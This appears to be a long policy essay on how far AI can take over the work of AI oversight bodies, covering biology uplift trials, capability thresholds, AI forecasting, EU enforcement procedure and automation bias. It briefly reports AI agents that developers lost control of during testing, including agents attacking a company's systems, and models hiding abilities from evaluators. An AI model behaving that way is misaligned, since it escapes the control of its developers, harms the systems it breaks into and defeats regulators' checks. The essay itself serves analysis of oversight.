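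Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the results were in, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast how many participants would succeed.

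| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for all three core tasks | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result for all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Actual result for growing cells alone | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

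Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked. So AI probably helped a little, mostly by helping people start tasks and get further through them.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as judging cell health by eye better from a demonstration than from text. This fits Collins's point about cycling in traffic, that some skills are hard to pass on in words.

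If AI had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Raising that chance to 90% would have taken about 870 participants, by a standard approximation. Even the actual trial used up to 24,000 hours of people's time in a laboratory. More labor of this kind can produce better evidence, but an AI reading documents can't supply it.

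### From mid-2025 models to late 2026

The newest model that participants used for more than a few days was GPT-5, which OpenAI released two weeks before the trial ended. The models available that summer often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, which held participants back on the assembly task. Newer models make fewer of these mistakes, and specialised biology tools can check for some of them automatically.

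The users have changed too. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work to a model. Someone who has used AI agents daily for a year would probably get more help from the same model.

The trial also tested only novices. A trained scientist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI might help her much more. In other respects the trial was easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

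Repeating the trial with current models would help but take months. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and developers have since released several generations of models. An overseer will nearly always have to extrapolate from trials of older models, and can't determine how far to extrapolate by reading more.

### Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2

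Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic already treats its strongest models as past the lower threshold.

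In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, but with looser biology safeguards for approved organisations (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence from Anthropic's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

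In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to solve a difficult scientific problem with the model's help. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without it, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

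The model's help had almost doubled by one measure, but the plans were still poor by another. Somebody at Anthropic had to decide how to combine the two results, since the numbers alone don't settle that. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. He also doubts that this method will detect a sudden jump before it happens, because someone will eventually find a way around the models' current weaknesses.

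That doubt seems justified, because some teams had trouble with the software around the model rather than with the model itself. If a user later builds better software, the model could become more dangerous without any new release to prompt a new test.

A trigger fixed in advance would make the decision easier to delegate, because anyone can compare a score with a limit. But the easiest scores to get can be the most misleading. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions where human experts averaged 0.22. Yet the models in Hong and colleagues' trial were already outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge, and they gave novices little help in the laboratory. Models would have crossed a limit set at the expert average long before anyone could show that crossing it mattered.

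Expert ratings come closer to measuring how serious a threat is, but they vary widely. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. The median rating is 3 and the mean is 2, so the choice of average affects what officials see.

Small panels can also miss a minority view. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. But if one in ten suitable experts would give that rating, a panel of eight would include none of them 43% of the time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on such human-run tests.

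The wording of a threshold also matters. Anthropic changed the higher threshold in August 2026, and Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version counts only the replacement of scarce experts. A model that made new weapons easier to develop in some other way might not cross it.

Anthropic acts before a model clearly crosses a threshold. In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell below the higher threshold, but it called that judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models and restricted access to some biological abilities. It did the same for Mythos 5.1. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles. Assessors would then face narrower questions, some of which a laboratory trial could answer.

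### When expert intuition is reliable

Someone still has to estimate the risk, and experts may not be good at it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuition works, but they mostly agreed when they compared their views in 2009. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, their joint paper, concluded that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Learning them takes practice with prompt, clear feedback.

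Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases, identified the signs the nurses were using and taught those signs to new nurses.

Kahneman's own early work didn't meet them. As a young man, he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an expert is right.

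Rare catastrophes offer neither regularity nor feedback. No biologist has watched dozens of AI-assisted attacks and learned which warnings were justified. Suppose one expert puts the chance of such an attack at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without an attack would favour the second estimate by odds of only 1.09 to 1. The odds would reach 10 to 1 after about 254 years without an attack.

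Estimating such a risk may therefore be a task that is limited by expert judgment and that nobody does well. Hiring two more senior specialists would shorten the wait for an opinion, but the opinions might be no more accurate, because hiring doesn't provide the missing feedback.

An office can, however, get feedback on parts of the problem. Hong and colleagues' trial gave forecasters a rare chance to check their beliefs, and they had misjudged both the effect of AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The core tasks as a whole proved harder than expected, while growing cells, which supposedly depends on hands-on teaching, proved easier. An office could have its experts write down a prediction before every such trial and track how accurate they are.

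AI could also make expert ratings more consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality tests. A researcher built a simple statistical model of how each clinician weighed the test results. The models were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they always gave the same answer to the same case. An AI could apply a biologist's rating scale the same way to all 240 pathways. This would remove her random errors but repeat any mistake in the scale.

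Another approach, expert elicitation, collects probability estimates from many people in a structured way. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to estimate the risks of catastrophe from AI, pandemics and other causes. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate.

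### AI as a forecaster

AI models have become good at forecasting ordinary events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main benchmark, ForecastBench. Models estimate the probabilities of future events, so they can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets, and software generates others from databases of conflicts, prices and economic statistics, as Epoch AI explains.

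The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

By July 2026, AI systems had largely closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a p-value of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 41% of the time. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15. The Institute interprets these results as parity rather than a lead for AI.

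Other evidence is less favourable to AI:

- **The human scores are old.** They come from a single round in 2024, as Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the point is fair. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.
- **Professionals were ahead elsewhere.** On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI trailed professional forecasters in four quarterly comparisons, by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The last of these covers spring 2025, but professionals still led individual AI systems on the site's newer ranking.
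- **Market prices give a lot away.** ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or AI, reliably beat that price.

Dominus's finding matters most for threat assessment, where there is usually no market price to start from. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* also notes that the ForecastBench questions with known answers tend to have short deadlines. Some threat questions also have short deadlines, but the most important ones don't.

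| Threat question | Does it resemble a forecasting question? |
|---|---|
| Will another developer report by June that its models broke into a real system? | Yes: it has a deadline, a clear answer and past cases |
| Will an openly available model match today's best virology score within a year? | Yes: it has a clear answer and a trend to extend |
| How many novices will complete a laboratory task with a new model's help? | Yes, but only if someone runs the trial |
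| Will a hostile state use AI in a weapons programme? | Partly: the answer may stay secret |
| How likely is an AI-assisted pandemic in the next ten years? | No: there are no past cases, and one decade reveals little |

An office could reasonably use AI for the questions in the first two rows now, and score its forecasts. A good record on those questions wouldn't show that its forecasts for the last row are reliable. If no pandemic occurs, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. That difference is far too small to show up in a ranking, even though the first probability is ten times the second.

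Asking many models doesn't solve this, because they may make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and neglected whether different models' errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two forecasts' errors is 0.5, averaging 100 of them is only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones. Human panels can have the same problem if their members consult the same AI. For example, an alert from the EU's Scientific Panel would be much weaker evidence if most of the experts who voted for it had asked the same model first.

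### What intelligence services know

Some of the evidence on threats is secret. Whether a dangerous ability leads to an attack depends on who wants to use it and what they can already do, and governments learn much of this from spies and intercepted messages. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the US intelligence community's judgment, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The public version of the assessment omits most of the evidence for this. A model trained on public text can repeat the conclusion but can't judge how strong the evidence is.

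Uncertainty about how many groups would attempt an attack can matter more than uncertainty about how much AI would help them. The top of Hong and colleagues' interval for how much AI helps on a typical task is about 3.5 times the bottom. If public evidence shows only that between 1 and 100 capable groups would attempt an attack, the top of that range is 100 times the bottom. An official with a good intelligence briefing might narrow the range for the number of groups considerably, while another laboratory trial could only narrow the range for AI's effect.

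Secret information isn't always an advantage. In earlier forecasting tournaments, superforecasters using public sources reportedly beat intelligence analysts with classified access by about 30%. But most questions in those tournaments were about elections, conflicts and other events that newspapers cover closely, and a small group planning an attack leaves far fewer public traces.

An agency could run a model on a secure network to search classified reports, which would save analysts a lot of reading. The model would still lack what analysts never write down, such as which informant tends to exaggerate. The British and American testing bodies belong to governments with large intelligence services, but the EU relies mainly on its member states for secret intelligence. Even with better models, the EU's AI Office may therefore have to estimate how many attackers there are without the best evidence.

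## Which parts of an enforcement decision can be delegated?

Unlike threat assessors, enforcement officials have to turn an uncertain estimate into an order or a fine that a company can challenge in court. The Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model maker under the AI Act yet, so the steps in an enforcement decision are easiest to follow in a hypothetical case.

Suppose a company releases a model in March 2026 and tells the AI Office that the model can't carry out a cyberattack without human help. In October, one of its engineers sends the Office an internal message suggesting that the model succeeded in a later test, which the company left out of its report.

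The AI Act gives the European Commission its enforcement powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedure for using them. Nobody has timed a real case, so the second column of the table is based on what the procedure requires.

| Step | What usually limits it | What AI can do | Who has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the case | Judgment, or absorption if officials don't grasp the warning | Check dates and compare the tip with earlier ones | The Commission, perhaps through one commissioner |
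| Assembling evidence | Mostly labor | Search, sort and build timelines | The Commission for access to the model, staff for most of the rest |
| Applying the legal standard | Judgment | Find similar cases and draft arguments for both sides | The commissioners together, if they impose a fine |
| Hearing the company | Labor to sort the reply, judgment to answer it | Match each objection to the evidence | The Commission |
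| Choosing a remedy | Judgment, then absorption | Calculate the maximum fine and compare past cases | The commissioners together, for a fine |
| Giving reasons | Labor to draft, judgment to check | Write the draft | The commissioners, who adopt the text |
| Defending the decision in court | Judgment | Research the law and draft filings | The Commission's lawyers argue, and judges decide |

### From a tip to a case file

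Software can check whether timing rules allow a case. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 don't face enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each formal request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

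Deciding whether the engineer's message deserves a case takes judgment, because the Commission isn't required to open proceedings. It can send questions and examine the model before it decides. If the danger looks serious and urgent, it can also keep a model off the market on a "prima facie" finding, meaning that a breach seems likely at first sight. This power won't help if officials take six weeks to understand the warning.

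Gathering evidence probably takes the most hours, and AI can do much of it. AI could compare the engineer's message with the test logs and list every statement the company made about cyberattacks. But a specialist has to decide what to ask for. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. Besides source code, it can ask for the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and everything the company's own staff can see. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the Commission is testing. An official who doesn't know how a model can hide an ability might ask only for an ordinary connection and miss the ability.

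Companies will also claim that many documents contain business secrets. The Commission has to weigh those claims document by document before it shows the file to anyone else. AI can propose the redactions, and lawyers can settle the disputed ones.

### Did the company break the law?

Article 55 of the Act required the company to evaluate its model with methods "reflecting the state of the art", and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine it only if it broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". Both requirements depend on what a competent developer would have done with the later test. Perhaps the company's testers thought the result was a fluke. An AI could summarise how ten other developers handle unclear results, but all ten might be careless, so someone would still have to decide whether the law requires more than they do.

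The company then has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings. The reply can't exceed 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or about 40,000 words, which a person can read in under three hours. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they only contain evidence and are proportionate, so the company could attach thousands of pages of test records. AI can match each objection to the relevant record. But an official who can change the outcome has to consider whether the objection is right, because otherwise the hearing would be a formality.

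The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full, unredacted file, so they will probably catch any passage an AI misquoted. But they might never learn how an AI chose the evidence or what instructions it followed, because they have no right to the Commission's internal documents.

Next the Commission chooses a remedy. It can impose a fine, order the company to add safeguards, or accept a binding promise to reduce the risk. Software can calculate the maximum fine, which is €1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of €50 billion, but choosing an amount up to that maximum requires judgment under the Act about the gravity and length of the breach. A promise can be just as hard to assess. Christoph warns that if talks produce only vague assurances, companies will conclude that the Office doesn't want a confrontation.

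### Who has to sign

EU restrictions on fully automated decisions protect individuals, not companies, so the need for an accountable person here comes from older rules. In 1986 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could let a single commissioner order an inspection. In 1994, in a case about PVC makers, it held that the commissioners must adopt a finding of infringement and the reasons for it together, and that nobody may then correct more than spelling and grammar. Both judgments concern competition law, but a fine under the AI Act is similar enough that the same rule probably applies.

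An AI could lawfully draft the decision, but the 27 commissioners would have to adopt it. Few of them can interpret a cybersecurity test, so they will depend on a short briefing. If the briefing leaves out the company's best objection, they will be responsible for a decision they didn't fully understand.

The EU treaties also require the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. A language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any outcome, including one that officials chose because a tool gave the company a high risk score. In that case, the stated reasons would mislead readers about why the Commission made the decision.

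Judges can look beyond the text of a decision to the expertise of the people behind it. In 1991 the Court struck down a Commission decision on whether a university could import an electron microscope duty-free. The Commission had relied on a group of experts, but nothing showed that they knew enough about chemistry, biology and geography to judge what the microscope was for. An office that replaced its specialists with a tool could lose a case for much the same reason.

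### Why discretion is hard to write down

Even when a breach is clear, officials have to decide whether to pursue it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court explained why judges seldom overrule an agency that chooses not to act. The agency has to consider whether anyone broke the law, whether it would win, whether it can spare the staff, and whether the case fits its wider policy.

Officials can list such factors, but the weight of each depends on the others. Good faith might count for a lot if the company had reported the missing test itself, but for little if the model had already helped someone attack a hospital. Proportionality also has to be weighed against precedent, because a mild penalty may suit this company but lead others to expect little punishment for hiding a test.

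An enforcement case can also affect companies outside it. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, so an office that counted only fines would have judged them failures. But Christoph argues that they made other platforms take the law more seriously.

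If the Commission's lawyers give a €500 million fine a 60% chance of surviving in court, its expected value is €300 million. That figure doesn't include how a defeat would affect later cases, or what the model might do during years of litigation, so an official might reasonably prefer a binding promise that takes effect next month.

Rules can still narrow the choice. Under the Commission's 2006 guidelines for competition cases, a fine starts from up to 30% of the relevant sales, multiplied by the number of years the breach lasted. Officials pick the percentage and can depart from the method when a case is unusual. They could write similar guidelines for the AI Act, but they would have few cases to learn from.

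### Would a machine be fairer?

The best argument for automating some of these choices is that people are inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. A fixed procedure would at least treat identical cases identically. It would also take seconds and avoid the conflicts of interest that arise when officials have former colleagues at the company.

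Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that governments should compare machines with human officials on the same task and use whichever does better. They object that critics often compare machines with an ideal official, when real officials get tired, follow the group and can't always explain their own reasons.

The law professor Danielle Citron warned in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers can change policy unintentionally when they turn law into code. Programmers in Colorado had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. People who lost benefits often couldn't find out why, which made the decisions hard to appeal.

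Having a person sign off on the machine's output doesn't necessarily solve this. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A commissioner who approves an AI's recommendation after a ten-minute briefing could be in that position.

The objections seem stronger for a handful of cases against AI companies. Consistency matters most when there are thousands of similar cases, and the AI Office has no past fines for a machine to learn from. Coglianese and Lai's comparison would also be hard to run, because nobody knows what the right fine is. But officials could have an AI apply their written criteria to every case, and explain in the file any time they depart from its result. This would make favoritism easier to spot without letting the machine decide.

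### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated a legal judgment on a large scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* puts the number of people who received debt notices higher, at 526,000.

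The scheme used simple arithmetic. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The government took their yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with their reports. If the numbers didn't match, the system automatically raised a debt.

A student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then live on benefits for the other half and correctly report no income. Her yearly income is A$13,000, so the formula assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, which makes it look as if she hid A$500 each time she claimed. An expert witness explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes stable earnings, which many people on benefits don't have.

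The department had used averaging before. According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the legal flaw was making averaging the *sole* basis for a debt. A mismatch is a fair reason to check someone's payslips, but Robodebt treated it as a finding of debt that the recipient had to disprove.

The government also had plenty of warnings. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging and several oversight bodies held inquiries, but the scheme continued. More tribunal rulings would probably have made little difference, because those in charge weren't acting on the existing ones. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and wiped the debts that relied on averaging, according to the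 Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

A large AI developer, by contrast, has expensive lawyers, and a wrong fine would probably lead to an immediate appeal rather than hundreds of thousands of unpaid debts. Officials can also read each file because there are only a few cases a year.

The danger of treating a rough indicator as proof also applies to AI enforcement. The AI Act's computing threshold is a rough indicator too, but lawmakers chose it, and companies can contest the result. An office would not have lawmakers' authority to let a tool treat a missing test as proof of negligence.

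The worst errors may also be failures to act. A company will contest an undeserved fine, but probably nobody will contest a tool's decision to close the engineer's tip. An office should therefore be at least as careful about deciding not to act as it is about imposing fines.

### What British regulators delegate

Regulators already use AI to find cases. DRCF (2026), a forum of four British regulators, reports that one of its members, the Competition and Markets Authority, built AI agents to check online shops. The agents go through purchases as a customer would and look for tricks such as drip pricing, in which a shop adds compulsory fees late in the checkout. The authority has since opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to a hundred others.

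Drip pricing suits this approach because the evidence is on the screen. An agent can record the first and last prices, and a junior official can check both in a minute. No similarly simple record would show that an AI company was negligent about a test.

Even for shopping websites, the Financial Conduct Authority concluded that human review remained essential. It had tried using language models to detect "sludge", meaning obstacles that make it hard to do things such as cancelling a subscription. The models could act out different kinds of customers and audit many sites quickly, but they sometimes misread pages.

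DRCF also reports that regulators test their tools against reference answers. These answers take a long time to write, and the method works best when the requirements are easy to put into words, so it suits labor-intensive tasks better than tasks that need expert judgment. One technique DRCF lists is forbidding the model to draw conclusions, which leaves the legal assessment to staff. However, the regulators are describing their own projects and give no error rates.

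### California against OpenAI

California's suit over the Hugging Face attack shows how much judgment an enforcement case needs. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 47 days after serving it with a subpoena. He relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances.

| What California argues | Work that AI could do | What people have to judge |
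|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | Collect its safety statements and compare them with internal policies | Whether those statements were likely to deceive people |
| The attack was foreseeable | Build a timeline of alerts and responses | Whether staff should have understood the alerts at the time |
| The testing is a public nuisance | List the systems that agents entered | Whether the risk interferes with a right the public shares |

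The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A clerk or an AI could compare the two lists. A lawyer and a technical expert would have to decide which of the undisclosed incidents were serious, and whether omitting them made OpenAI's public statements misleading.

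California Attorney General Rob Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, neither more readers nor better AI would have helped much, because there was little to read. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesman said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

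OpenAI also objects that California has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Other developers' models did break into real systems during tests, so a rule that treated all such incidents alike might have produced several lawsuits. Bonta could answer that this case was much worse because hundreds of agents attacked one company for two and a half days, after weeks of warning signs. Either way, he has to publicly defend his judgment about whom to sue.

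California's courts also have to judge, case by case, what counts as a violation, and the size of the penalty depends on the answer. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counts as one violation, the total is $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Software can calculate either total once the court has decided what to count.

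Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger. If he wins, someone will have to specify how isolated the test machines must be, who watches the agents, and when staff must stop them. A vague order would be hard to enforce, but a very detailed one could be out of date within a few model releases.

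## Can an agency with few experts use what the tools produce?

Suppose AI tools find eight serious problems in developers' files in a year. The agency's staff recognise four of them as serious and can defend two of those when the companies object. One of the two reaches an official who understands it well enough to act. If a better tool found 16 problems and half still got through each of these three steps, the agency would act on two. If the agency kept the old tool but 80% got through each step, it would act on about four.

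A more sensitive tool can leave a specialist seeing fewer serious findings. Suppose she has time to examine only 20 findings and picks them at random. If a tool produces 40 findings, four of them serious, she will see two serious ones on average. If a new tool produces 400, eight of them serious, she will probably see none, unless someone has ranked them well.

Losses like these have already happened. OpenAI's responders saw the agents' message board in June 2026 and let the test continue. The outsiders who investigated the break-in didn't have time to use much of what their analysis agents wrote. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, warn that a safety case doesn't ensure that the people relying on it understand the risks. They advise reviewers to look for evidence that those people do.

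### How other regulators keep up

Regulators of other new technologies have had to learn quickly too. *Regulatory Capacity*, a study George Washington University published in September 2026, compares American regulators of gene therapies with those of connected and self-driving vehicles. It examines whether public agencies build absorptive capacity (the ability to recognise and use new knowledge) in the same ways as firms.

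The study apparently draws on the interviews in *The capacity challenge* (2023), a dataset on the same question and two cases. Researchers interviewed 33 people, 19 about gene editing and 14 about vehicles, usually for about an hour. The interviewees worked for agencies, companies, consultancies or universities.

Well-funded agencies invested in expertise much as firms do. Those that lacked money or couldn't recruit found other ways to learn, and some preferred these because building up staff would have taken too long. The researchers concluded that in many cases regulators understood the technology as well as the companies did.

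Agencies also spent resources helping people outside the agency take in, translate and use new findings, which the study calls "convening" and "seeding". It describes absorptive capacity in this setting as a public good, meaning everyone can benefit from it. In AI oversight, convening might mean getting rival developers and academics to agree on how to check whether a model is hiding an ability. Seeding might mean paying a university to train people to run that check.

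Gene therapies fitted the existing approval process of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Public Sector Technical Capacity* (Keller and Taymor, 2019) found that the agency's earlier experience with gene therapies had prepared it adequately for gene editing, and that it kept a visible presence among the scientists developing the technology. Self-driving cars fitted existing regulation less well, because federal regulators set standards for vehicles while the states license drivers. Frontier AI looks more like self-driving cars, since one model can raise questions about biology, cyberattacks and contract law at the same time.

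It is uncertain whether AI overseers can copy these agencies. The public transcripts date from 2018 to 2020, and interviews can show how agencies learn but not whether their decisions improve as a result. BioCentury's *Embedding learning in FDA's DNA* (2025) is less favorable, calling the FDA's efforts to use outside perspectives "sporadic" and "underpowered". Companies also had a reason to support the agencies in the study, because agency approval lets them sell their products. The EU AI Office doesn't approve models before release, so developers gain less from helping it learn.

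### Does AI help people who lack expertise?

AI might let an office build this capacity faster. Management researchers distinguish *potential* absorptive capacity, the ability to take in and understand new knowledge, from *realised* capacity, the ability to adapt and use it. In *Minds and machines*, Pedota draws on earlier research and interviews at eight firms built around AI to argue that AI can help with every stage of this process, provided the firm has people who can interpret and adjust the AI and fit it into the firm's work. If that holds for public bodies, an office with few experts may get the least from AI.

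Some trials point the other way. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss. The participants had to read several sources, diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. The researchers randomly chose which of them could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

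Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. With AI, the gap shrank by about three quarters, to 0.139. But the task supplied all the information participants needed, so it was closer to checking whether a report is consistent than to judging whether a test was too easy.

Better-looking work may also hide remaining problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI made staff faster and raised their customer ratings, especially for those who had been rated lowest. It did not significantly change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. An oversight office could write clearer reports with AI and still miss as many problems as before.

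In other trials, AI widened the gaps between users. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject using either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised the average score, but people who were poor at questioning it and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain. An office might therefore get more from AI by training its generalists to check the answers, without making them specialists.

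*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) suggests why the results differ. Less skilled people gain most from AI on well-defined tasks, while skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. This distinction between tasks is close to the one between labor and judgment.

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) offers another explanation, that weak users suffer when they have to check the AI's output themselves. It cites an older experiment in which an AI mentor gave Kenyan entrepreneurs similar advice. Strong performers did better with it and weak performers did worse, because the two groups chose different advice to follow.

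Dang and Nguyen studied the reverse arrangement in an economics course at a British university, where a tutor checked AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides before students saw them. They estimate that this cut the share of marks below an important grade boundary by 24.7 percentage points, and that the weakest students gained most. The study wasn't randomized, and any extra material might have helped weak students, even if no tutor had checked it.

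An oversight office could try the same thing. Suppose twenty generalists use an AI-written guide to biology tests, and each would otherwise need ten hours of a specialist's help. If the specialist spends 30 hours checking the guide once, she saves 170 hours. This works for guidance that many people reuse, but not for an AI's analysis of one company's appendix, because someone has to check each new analysis.

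### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine didn't flag.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* measured how wrong AI advice affected physicians' diagnoses in a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its answers, each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

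The physicians averaged 84.9% accuracy in the group given normal advice and 73.3% in the group given flawed advice. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, its accuracy probably fell by about 23 points on the cases with errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Expertise only partly protects people from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). They saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system, and 12 of the last 40 were deliberately wrong.

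| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so those cases alone would give a manager no reason to pay for experience.

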